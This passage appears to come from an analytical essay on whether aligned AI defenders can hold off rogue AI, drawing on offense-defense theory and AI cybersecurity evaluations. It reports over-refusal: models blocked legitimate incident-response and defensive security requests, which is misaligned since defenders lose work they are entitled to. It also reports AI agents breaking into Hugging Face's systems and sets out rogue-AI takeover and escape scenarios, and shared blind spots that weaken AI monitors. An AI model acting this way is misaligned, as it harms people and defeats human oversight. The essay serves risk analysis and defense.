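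False alarms are the main reason not to approve every defensive action in advance. If a monitor checks 10,000 events a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, it raises ten false alarms a day. If each one disconnected the company's network until a person completed a four-hour review, the company would be offline most of the time. An attacker who knew the rule could also set off alarms to make the defender disconnect the network. A misaligned defender could abuse any power it was given in advance. Owners can reduce that risk by restricting the AI to their own machines and making each action expire unless a person renews it.

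People can also decide faster. After the July attack, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that serious alerts would now reach a staff member within minutes on any day of the week. In the example, a 30-minute decision would let the defender finish at minute 40, which would still be too slow for a ten-minute attack.

The real attack lasted four days and spread over a weekend, so a four-hour wait for approval would probably not have decided the outcome. This is only one case, and attacks may get much faster, but so far slow detection looks like a bigger problem than slow approval.

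### Fragile people and reckless opponents

A defender has to protect everything people need, including food, clean air and working hospitals. A rogue system that doesn't care about people can threaten any of these, and it may not need its own weapons. In a comment on the LessWrong version of Barten and Martin's post, Seth Herd called nuclear weapons "the gun humanity has pointed at its own head". A rogue system could try to start a war between nuclear states instead of fighting them itself.

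Such a war would also hurt a rogue system for as long as it depended on human labor. This dependence gives the system a selfish reason to avoid the worst attacks, but not to avoid threatening them.

Concern for side effects also slows a defender before anyone is in danger. Suppose that shutting down a large cloud provider for a day would cost $1 billion and that the attack it might be hosting would do $20 billion of damage. A defender who weighs these costs should shut it down only if the chance of a real attack is above 5 percent. The attacker can work freely until the evidence reaches that point, and it doesn't have to weigh such costs itself.

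Rogue systems may also accept much worse odds. Barten and Martin argue that an AI that expects its developer to replace it in a few months might attempt a takeover with little chance of success, since it would lose everything by waiting. An attack is therefore more likely to come early, from a system too weak to win, and people would learn from it.

The agents in July were not especially reckless. Forlini reports that whenever they issued a destructive command to a cloud service, they used a setting that only simulates the result. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical report said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Most of the 17,600 actions failed, but this hardly hindered the agents because they could keep trying. A defender that made thousands of failed changes to a live network might do more damage than the attack.

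### Whether people would trust the defender

Byrnes's point about trust applies even when the defender is aligned, because its owners cannot be sure that it is. An aligned AI that asks for more power to stop a threat looks the same from outside as a misaligned AI that made up the threat.

The value of giving a defender more freedom depends on the risk of restricting it. Suppose a rogue system has a 5 percent chance of taking over this year if the defender must ask permission to act, and a 1 percent chance if the defender can act freely. Freeing the defender lowers that risk by 4 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if people think the chance that the defender would then take over is below about 4 percent. If faster attacks raised the risk under a restricted defender to 30 percent, the same reasoning would favor freeing a defender that had up to a 29 percent chance of taking over. People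 could therefore end up handing power to systems they barely trust, and rogue systems would gain from exaggerating the threat.

Responsible owners may also hold back a defender they do trust. Byrnes counts responsible people's reluctance to use AGIs aggressively among the obstacles to defense. Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, imagines a world in which every AGI obeys its owner. He thinks the first owner to attack would probably win, by hiding while the AGI improved its intelligence and its weapons. Herd says he knows of good arguments that his scenario is not inevitable. One is that defenders also benefit from extra computing power and factories, which a responsible owner can build openly long before anyone attacks.

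### When safety training gets in the way

Developers may also have to give up some performance to make an AI system safe, a loss often called the *alignment tax*. *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?* lists this tax among the factors that would determine whether a defensive AI could stay ahead. The clearest evidence for it comes from computer security, where models that refuse to help criminals also refuse requests from the victims of those crimes.

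To analyze the July attack, Hugging Face's staff had to give a model large numbers of the attackers' real commands. They first tried leading commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because, Hugging Face wrote, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team switched to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The refusals delayed the analysis but did not prevent it. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

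In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 legitimate requests that students made to AI models during an American competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2 percent of the requests.

| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analyzing malicious software | 34.3% |
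| Looking for weaknesses | 22.7% |
| Responding to an intrusion | 18.9% |
| Reading system logs | 0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent of requests, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and Meta's Llama 3.3 6.6 percent. Students who said they had permission were refused more often, 21.8 percent of the time compared with 11.6 percent for other students. Those students might have been asking for riskier things, so Campbell and colleagues reworded their refused requests to leave out the claim of permission. The refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7 percent. The researchers suggest that models have learned to treat such claims as a trick because attackers often make them.

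These refusals could add up for an AI agent that works alone. If refusals were independent, an agent that had to analyze malicious software, respond to the intrusion and then strengthen the system would get through all three tasks without a refusal only about 30 percent of the time. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because refusals tend to cluster on similar requests and developers can program an agent to reword a request. All three models also date from 2024, and Campbell and colleagues counted vague answers as refusals. But the Hugging Face case shows that the problem remained in 2026.

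Developers can relax the safeguards for customers they have vetted, as OpenAI did when it gave a small group of testers the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra. The customer's account then serves as proof of permission, so the model doesn't have to judge whether a stranger is telling the truth. This helps only organizations approved before they need it, and an attacker who stole an approved account would get the same abilities. The other solution, which Hugging Face recommends, is for defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. They give up some ability by doing this, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones in computer security.

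### What the defenders have

Barten and Martin also list things that a lawful defender can get but a rogue system may not, including money, staff, public credibility and the authorities' cooperation. Cooperation can spread one discovery to many defenders. For example, the agents had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in JFrog's software, and JFrog fixed it after OpenAI reported it. Aligned systems doing ordinary jobs also leave a rogue system fewer ways to earn money. They cannot compete for income from theft and fraud, though, and Barten and Martin note that a system might need only a small income to attempt a takeover.

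Defenders know their own systems better than an intruder does. OpenAI acknowledged that by the time its teams contacted Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff and AI agents had already stopped the intrusion and begun to contain the damage.

A defender also doesn't have to hide. Suppose a rogue system has broken into 10,000 machines, and their owners would notice if it used more than 5 percent of their capacity. It can use at most the equivalent of 500 machines without being noticed, while a company that openly rents 10,000 can use them all. The hidden system also risks detection every time it sends a message or spends money.

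The developer of a rogue system usually has the most useful advantage, because it can switch off every copy on its own machines. OpenAI deactivated its prototype after the attack, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access to it. If copies had escaped, the company could still have tested its own copy to learn how the others were likely to behave, and shared the results. A rogue system can likewise download a defender's open-weight model and practice against it in private, so defenders who use such models to avoid refusals make themselves easier to study.

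## When one successful attack is enough

A defender who stops nearly every attack can still fail if a single successful attack would be catastrophic. In such cases, even a large and well-behaved majority of AI systems protects people only if defense takes few enough resources that they can stop almost every attack. The theory of when defense takes so few resources comes from the study of war.

### Offense-defense theory

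In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis tried to explain why states that only want to be safe still arm against one another. When one state buys weapons to protect itself, its neighbors feel less safe and buy more of their own, which is known as the security dilemma. Jervis argued that the dilemma is much weaker when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and when defense has the advantage, meaning that territory is easier to hold than to take. He separated the question of how much a defender must spend to offset each dollar spent on attack from the question of whether it is better to strike first.

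Governments have badly misjudged whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Before 1914 most European leaders expected attackers to win quickly, as Prussia had under Bismarck, but trenches and machine guns held attackers up for years. Britain and France then prepared for another defensive war, and Germany overran France in six weeks in 1940. These leaders had centuries of warfare to learn from, so estimates of the balance for attacks that nobody has yet tried deserve even less confidence.

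Scholars also disagree about how to measure the balance, and some doubt that anyone can. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. That ratio applies only to a particular pair of opponents and a particular goal. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, an essay from the blog The Course Correct, describes a mountainous country with a small population. An attacker might need to outspend the country three to one to seize half its territory, but only match its spending to seize all of it, because the defenders could not cover the whole country. So there may be no general answer to whether AI favors attack or defense.

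A large offensive advantage is not always worse for states than a small one. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do worst when offense has an intermediate advantage, because they have to arm heavily to deter each other and any war is large. A greater advantage makes war more likely but also quicker and less destructive. This finding gives little reassurance about an attack that could kill most people at once.

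### Why growth can help attackers first and defenders later

AI may let attackers and defenders both do far more than they can now. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens when both sides' investments grow together. The balance can change, though some definitions of it assume that if $3 million of attack just beats $1 million of defense, $6 million just beats $2 million. For example, a wall along half a border does little good because the attacker goes around it, while a wall along the whole border might work very well. Partly because of the cost, France did not extend the Maginot Line, its chain of forts facing Germany, along the Belgian border, and Germany's invasion plan took advantage of the gap.

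Garfinkel and Dafoe modeled an invasion across a front with, for example, ten points where the attacker might break through. Each side can usefully commit at most one unit of troops to each point, and the attacker loses two units for every unit of defenders it destroys. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates on as few points as possible. The table shows what happens when the two armies are the same size.

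| Units in each army | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Units that break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |

Growth helps the attacker only at first. Breakthroughs stop growing at two to three units, then shrink to nothing at five, because the defender has enough troops at every point to inflict heavy losses. The Normandy landings of 1944 illustrate the same effect. The Allies misled the Germans about where they would land, so the Germans had to spread their troops along the coast. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that much larger armies on both sides could have let the Germans hold every plausible beach, while much smaller ones could have left the Allies too weak to achieve their aims inland.

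Their second model considers a program with 100 flaws, which attackers and defenders search for independently. An attacker can use a flaw only if the defenders have not found it. If each side finds 10, the attacker will have about 9 that the defenders missed. If each finds 50, it will have about 25, and if each finds 90, it will have about 9 again. As both sides' tools for finding flaws improved, attackers would therefore benefit at first and defenders later. Defenders would also benefit if both sides' tools tended to find the same flaws, so the similarity among AI systems that makes them poor monitors of one another would be useful here.

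The turning point comes much later if one flaw is enough. When each side finds 99 of the 100 flaws, the defenders have missed only one, but the attacker has a 99 percent chance of having found it. If an attack needed four flaws at once, defenders who had missed three would be safe from it. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four flaws. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but developers change real software all the time and can add flaws when they do.

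Defenders may never reach the turning point in some fields. If each missile aimed at a ship meets one interceptor that works 80 percent of the time, an average of 2 missiles in 10 get through, or 20 in 100, so the ship is worse off if both sides build more at the same rate. More interceptors per missile would help, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could fill the sky with enough of them to block every path, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. Drones that can hover and fight several attackers in turn might be able to block every path. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens to future work.

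These models give reason to doubt any forecast that assumes a fixed ratio, such as the 10 to 1 or 100 to 1 that Greenblatt discussed with Barak. AI could take both sides through a dangerous period before it made defense easier, and nobody knows how long that period would last.

### Has the balance ever changed much?

Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023) that history gives little support to fears of a sudden offensive advantage. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have not taken over the internet. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper, with no noticeable effect on biological attacks. The share of people killed in war each year varied a great deal between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend, even as armies moved from swords to airstrikes.

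Tabarrok suggests that this is because attackers must also defend. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and a hacker has to protect their own computers. He thinks anyone who expects AI to break the pattern needs a lot of evidence.

Critics mostly accept that the trend is flat but deny that it measures the offense-defense balance. Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, points out that strong defense can make wars longer and deadlier, as in the First World War. Readers of Tabarrok's post added that people put valuable things online only because they can mostly defend them. One reader argued that the balance in computer security had changed radically, because anyone can now download encryption that even governments probably cannot break. That change favored defenders, but it still counts against the claim that the balance is stable.

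O'Keefe's most important point is that a temporary advantage can be enough. A conquered people gains nothing if defense becomes easier a century later. He also doubts that an AI would have to defend itself against its own weapons. For example, it could poison the air if it no longer needed people to maintain its machines. An AI that still relied on people to run its power plants would be indirectly vulnerable to its own pathogens, as one of Tabarrok's readers noted.

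O'Keefe adds that the worst wars have become deadlier. In Tabarrok's data, no conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000, but several did in each later century. Another reader thought this was mainly because more of the world now fights at the same time. By this reader's figure, the English Civil War killed about 4.5 percent of the population, but it hardly affected the global death rate.

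Tabarrok's evidence is good evidence against the assumption that every new technology favors attackers, but it is much weaker evidence about rare disasters. If the chance of an attack that ended civilization were 0.5 percent each year, there would still be a 5 percent chance of 600 years passing without one, yet the risk over the next century would be about 39 percent. The historical record is also limited because nobody had weapons capable of such an attack for most of those 600 years, and because the statistics could be compiled only if no such attack had succeeded.

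### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing one through luck, not caution, and they cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

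In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. These are very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded many colleagues to keep quiet without telling them the secret, and others would soon have discovered it anyway. Many cities would then probably have been destroyed, even if almost nobody wanted that.

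Three features of the present world would make such a technology fatal, according to Bostrom:

1. States cannot reliably detect and stop individuals or small groups who are preparing something illegal.
2. States have no reliable way to solve global problems together when their vital interests are at stake.
3. People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual".

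His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes these features enough. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His main remedies, much stronger policing and global governance, raise problems of their own.

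The danger depends on both how easy an attack is and how much harm it does. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, terrorism would become much worse, but most cities would probably survive. If the same people could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom expects that civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years.

### A thousand possible attackers

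Suppose 1,000 people, groups or AI systems could each attempt an attack of this kind, and each has a 1 percent chance of trying in a given year. If defenders stop 99.9 percent of attempts, each actor's chance of succeeding that year is 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1000, or about 1 percent. If defenders stop only 90 percent of attempts, that chance rises to about 63 percent.

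| Possible attackers | 90% stopped | 99% stopped | 99.9% stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |

On average, 990 of the 1,000 actors do nothing wrong in a given year, but that doesn't cancel out an attack by one of the others. The 990 lower the risk only if they help stop more attempts or make others less likely to try. If the number of actors able to attack grows tenfold, defenders must cut the share of attempts that succeed to a tenth of what it was to keep the risk the same. Even a risk of 1 percent a year adds up to about 40 percent over 50 years.

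The calculation assumes that actors decide independently. Copies of one AI model might all attack in the same year or not at all, which would make attacks rarer but harder to stop. The calculation also leaves out learning. A failed attack shows defenders what to fix, and a successful one might inspire imitators.

### Is any single field enough for a takeover?

Barten and Martin apply similar reasoning to fields of attack. They argue that a rogue AI defeats the whole defense if it wins in any one field that is sufficient for a takeover, however strong the defense is elsewhere. They call this the single domain theorem. If there were five such fields and defenders had an independent 95 percent chance of holding each, they would have about a 77 percent chance of holding all five.

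The theorem is true almost by definition, so the important question is whether any field is sufficient. Barten and Martin imagine an AI that escapes from its developer, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to fire again unless people obey. This plan requires hacking, persuasion and control of a weapon, and it also requires people to give in to the threat.

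Defenders have to block every route an attacker could take, but they only have to block one step of an attack that requires several. If four routes each had a 50 percent chance of working, at least one would work 94 percent of the time. If an attack needed four steps, each with a 50 percent chance of working, it would succeed 6 percent of the time. Six percent is probably too low for a very capable AI, because a system good enough to succeed at one step is more likely to succeed at the others.

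Mass harm is easier to achieve than takeover. The Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's people, well above Bostrom's threshold for devastation, yet most European states survived. A pathogen that killed most people today would also kill the workers who keep an AI's data centers running. A computer attack might shut down banks and power grids, but it would not by itself stop people from disconnecting machines or give the attacker control of armies. As long as AI systems depend on people, it is hard to name one field in which a win would clearly be enough for takeover.

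An AI that has carried out one attack could gain power by credibly threatening another, since a government might give up control of something important to prevent it. Once robots could do the work an AI now needs people for, the AI could complete a takeover by killing enough people, so a successful biological attack alone might be sufficient.

### Deterrence, recovery and layers of defense

Deterrence reduces the number of attempts. If the threat of punishment cut each actor's yearly chance of trying from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, a defense that stopped 90 percent of attempts would leave a yearly risk of a successful attack of about 10 percent instead of 63 percent. Bostrom describes how missile submarines made nuclear deterrence more stable, because neither superpower could expect to destroy the other's submarines in a first strike. If submarines had been easy to track, each side might have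 attacked for fear that the other would attack first.

Rogue AI systems are hard to deter in this way. Defenders have to know who attacked, and Hugging Face did not know who owned the agents that broke into its systems. The attacker must also have something to lose, and a system that expects its developer to replace it soon may have nothing to lose. Deterrence should work better on the companies and governments that run AI systems, if others can hold them responsible for what those systems do.

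If society can recover from attacks, one success may no longer be enough to cause catastrophe. Suppose society could absorb one successful attack a year but not two. With 1,000 actors and a defense that stops 90 percent of attempts, the yearly risk of catastrophe would fall from 63 percent to about 26 percent. With a defense that stops 99.9 percent, it would fall from 1 percent to about one in 20,000. Recovery therefore reduces risk by a larger factor when defenders already stop nearly all attacks. It doesn't help against an attack that leaves nobody able to rebuild.

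Time also matters because, as Bostrom notes, a vulnerability can close when people develop adequate protection. A 1 percent yearly risk adds up to about 10 percent over a decade, while a 63 percent yearly risk reaches 95 percent in three years. At the higher rate, a protective technology that took five years to develop would almost certainly arrive too late.

Layered defense combines several imperfect checks so that one may catch what another misses. If an attack had to pass ten independent checks that each caught half of all attempts, only about one attempt in 1,000 would get through. But if all ten checks shared a blind spot that covered a tenth of attempts, the defense would stop only about 90 percent. With 1,000 possible attackers, the yearly risk would again be about 63 percent. Ten AI monitors built on the same base model could easily share such a blind spot, and attackers who found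 it would use it for more than a tenth of their attempts.

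## Attack and defense in computer security

Computer security is the best place to test whether defenders can hold off attackers, because researchers have measured AI's performance in both attack and defense, and criminals already use it. A defender who finds a flaw in a program usually reports it to the developers, who write, check and publish a fix that everyone running the program then has to install. An attacker who finds the flaw works out how to break in through it, and uses it until the developers find out. Security researchers call a flaw a *zero-day* while its developers don't know about it, because they have had no days to fix it.

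AI has made finding flaws much faster for both attackers and defenders, and it has begun to speed up writing fixes. It has done much less to speed up installing them, which depends on slow organizations and on equipment that may be decades old.

### How well AI systems attack

AISI tests models on short tasks that each require one skill, and on simulated company networks that a model has to take over from start to finish. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level short tasks. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 percent of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It was also the first model to finish a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. It finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16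 for the next best model.

Three successes in ten attempts could plausibly come from a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. But a later version of the same model finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts, and also solved a second range that no earlier model had solved.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures progress by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this time was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, which is about sixfold growth a year instead of threefold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above the faster trend. AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a new trend, partly because it had only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all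 six every time.

Nobody was defending those networks, so AISI built a harder one called Zero Energy, with help from a security company and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It had automated protection software, stricter controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

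AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network was small, with no cloud services or real users. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. Other facts suggest the test understated the danger. AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The NCSC's Peter Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

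The most important limitation for the balance-of-power argument is that no person or AI was watching the network. AISI has good evidence that the strongest models can defeat fixed protections, but it has not yet reported how they perform against an equally strong AI defender.

Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model reaches the Critical level in computer security if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, and in September it named Astra its first Critical model.

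Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, is slightly more reassuring. The model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two assessments can both be right, since a target can be well protected without being fully hardened. Astra scored 100 percent at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its score for avoiding detection rose only from 51 to 52 percent. If that pattern continues, defenders who watch their networks closely will keep an advantage that fixed protections don't give them.

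Criminals have not needed the strongest models. In November the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free tool that lets AI models run intrusions and lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. Some attackers using it went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Attackers mostly used it with cheap Chinese models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports numerous incidents involving such tools, but adds that the tools exploit the same flaws by the same methods as before, only faster and against more organizations.

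### Finding the flaws first

Defenders can use the same abilities to search their own programs for flaws. They have some advantages at this stage, since they have the source code and permission to look, and they can search a program before anyone else has it. In 2024, for example, Google's Big Sleep agent found a serious flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, and the developers fixed it before it reached an official release.

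The most controlled evidence comes from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. The organizers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair them without human help. Together they found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, but these systems ran on models that are now more than a year old.

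Companies have since searched for flaws on a much larger scale. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its Aardvark agent found 92 percent of the known and planted flaws in a set of test programs. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave about 50 organizations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. Davison's *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026) reports that they had found more than 10,000 flaws by June. By July the number of verified flaws had reached 129,000, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic expects the true figure to be at least five times higher, because it surveyed only some of its partners.

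Those figures are self-reported, but smaller projects support the general picture. In a two-week exercise, AISI used AI models to search a test version of its own research platform and found an error that would have let attackers impersonate other users.

Cheap searching widens the range of targets for attackers. Florian Roth of Nextron Systems argues, in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), that skilled human attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets and mostly left everyone else alone. AI agents can examine a small firm's forgotten web pages as thoroughly as a bank's. If an attempt cost $168, as the median Zero Energy run did, and only one in 50 succeeded, each successful break-in would cost $8,400. Small organizations rarely have security staff, and few belong to a program like Glasswing.

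Defenders therefore probably gain more at this stage when somebody is responsible for a program and looks for its flaws before release, while attackers probably gain more from old code that nobody maintains. Finding a flaw first helps defenders only if they then finish the rest of the cycle.

### Writing and checking the fix

So far, discovery has far outpaced repair. In September 2026, the public ledger of Anthropic's findings in open-source programs listed 26,153 findings and 202 fixes, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). By November it listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws. The ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings in two months, but only 15 fixes.

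The gap overstates the failure somewhat. Anthropic had published only 7,349 of the findings, and many of the rest may be unchecked. CNA reports that Anthropic had verified 5,500 flaws from its own open-source scanning by October. The 217 fixes would be about 4 percent of those, which is still very low. Some developers may also have fixed flaws that the ledger doesn't yet list as fixed.

Checking reported flaws takes people's time. The developers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, so they had to read more than two reports for every real flaw. Whoever runs the scanner spends little, but many of the open-source developers who check its reports are volunteers. Anthropic is also short of people and describes itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security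 Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

AI can take over more of this work by sending a tested fix with each report. Google said in October 2025 that its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects over six months. People still reviewed every fix, since a bad one can break a program for millions of users. Attackers have no equivalent review, and a failed attempt usually loses them only a little money.

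### Installing it everywhere

Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so defenders need to install the fix before attackers exploit the flaw. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that attackers took an average of 63 days to start exploiting a flaw in 2018 and 2019 but only five days in 2023. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organizations took about 55 days to install half of the available fixes for flaws that attackers were known to be using. Both findings predate the models that AISI tested in 2026.

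Suppose half the machines running a program get the fix within a certain time, half of the remaining machines get it in the next period of the same length, and so on. The table shows how many machines are still exposed when attackers are ready.

| Time to fix half the machines | Attackers ready in 30 days | In 5 days | In 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 days | 69% | 94% | 99% |
| 7 days | 5% | 61% | 91% |
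| 1 day | almost none | 3% | 50% |

With the Mandiant and Verizon figures, 94 percent of machines would still be exposed when the attacks began. Faster attackers could raise that share only slightly, but it would fall to 3 percent if organizations took one day instead of 55 to install fixes. Even then, half the machines would be exposed to attackers who needed only a day, so Haigh's advice to fix flaws within hours is reasonable.

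Few organizations can follow it for everything they own. A laptop can update itself overnight, but a power station may have to stop generating before anyone can update its control software, and the manufacturer may no longer exist. The NCSC's annual report describes old systems in the energy sector that nobody meant to connect to the internet, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*.

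AI can help with part of this problem. Companies often avoid a fix that comes only with a new version of a program, because the new version might break other things. IBM and Red Hat therefore rewrite fixes to fit the older versions their customers still run. They have found and fixed more than 400 unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries, and a Red Hat manager called adapting the fixes "the real work", according to Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026). Companies outside the IBM and Red Hat program have to wait for the public fix.

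Many break-ins do not begin with a flaw that a patch could fix. ITPro reports that 88 percent of incidents at large British organizations began in one of four ways, including deceptive messages and the misuse of genuine accounts. Against these attacks, defenders rely on detecting the intruder, so delays in approving a response matter here too. Roth says an alert can arrive in seconds, but the decision to shut down an important system can still take an hour.

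CISA advises organizations to approve and test some responses in advance and to name who may carry them out. ARTEX attacks are also noisy. Ireland's cybersecurity agency suggests setting up decoys, which legitimate users have no reason to touch, because tools that favor speed over stealth are likely to trigger them. AI therefore helps attackers most when defenders aren't monitoring their systems or don't have permission to respond.

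### Giving defenders the strongest models first

Developers can give defenders time by letting them use a strong model before attackers have anything similar. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and in October 2026 it replaced its separate programs with one that has three levels of access. The first covers work such as analyzing malicious software, the second adds authorized attacks on an organization's own systems, and the third is for a small group that tests power grids, flight systems and payments between banks. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet this group. OpenAI's Daybreak program also gives defenders wider access and looser safeguards.

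The value of the head start depends on how quickly defenders can use it. Open-weight models trail the frontier by a few months, and Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. Suppose defenders have a head start of 150 days, and half of the remaining unpatched machines get a fix every 55 days. If developers published all the fixes on the first day, about 15 percent of machines would still be exposed at the end. If finding, checking and fixing the flaws took the first 90 days, about 47 percent would still be exposed.

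Early access helps less against a rogue system. A copy that escaped from its developer would have the model's full abilities from the start, possibly before any outside defender had used the model. Companies chosen for early access would be better protected only if they had already used an earlier model to repair their systems.

### Software with fewer flaws to find

The strongest argument that defenders can gain a lasting advantage is that some kinds of flaw can be eliminated. Programs written in older languages such as C can mistakenly read or change memory they should not touch. Microsoft said in 2019 that about 70 percent of the security flaws it fixed each year were of this kind. *Memory-safe* languages, such as Rust, prevent nearly all of these mistakes. Google began writing most new Android code in such languages, and the share of Android's flaws that came from memory mistakes fell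 from 76 percent in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, even though most of the old code remained.

AI could also make rewriting the old code much cheaper. But a rewritten program may behave differently from the original in ways that affect other programs, and it can still have bugs unrelated to memory, such as showing one customer another customer's account.

In *formal verification*, engineers write an exact description of what a program must do, then prove mathematically that the code does it for every possible input, and a computer checks the proof. Ordinary testing covers only the inputs that someone tried. In 2009 researchers finished such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof took roughly 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of code. At that rate, a million-line program would need about 2,300 person-years.

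AI could reduce the work of proving that a program meets its description more easily than the work of ordinary fixes. A checking program rejects wrong proofs, so people don't have to read thousands of doubtful attempts. People still have to check the description, since a program can meet a bad one perfectly. A proof also covers only what people have described. When researchers tested compilers (programs that translate code into instructions for a machine) with millions of random inputs, they found errors in every compiler. The errors they found in CompCert, which has a proof, were in parts that the proof did not cover.

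If defenders had removed every flaw from their software, a rogue AI with a hundred times their computing power would have none to find. This is the limiting case of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of flaw finding. Flawless software would still not protect people from stolen passwords, dishonest employees or faulty hardware.

### The years before that

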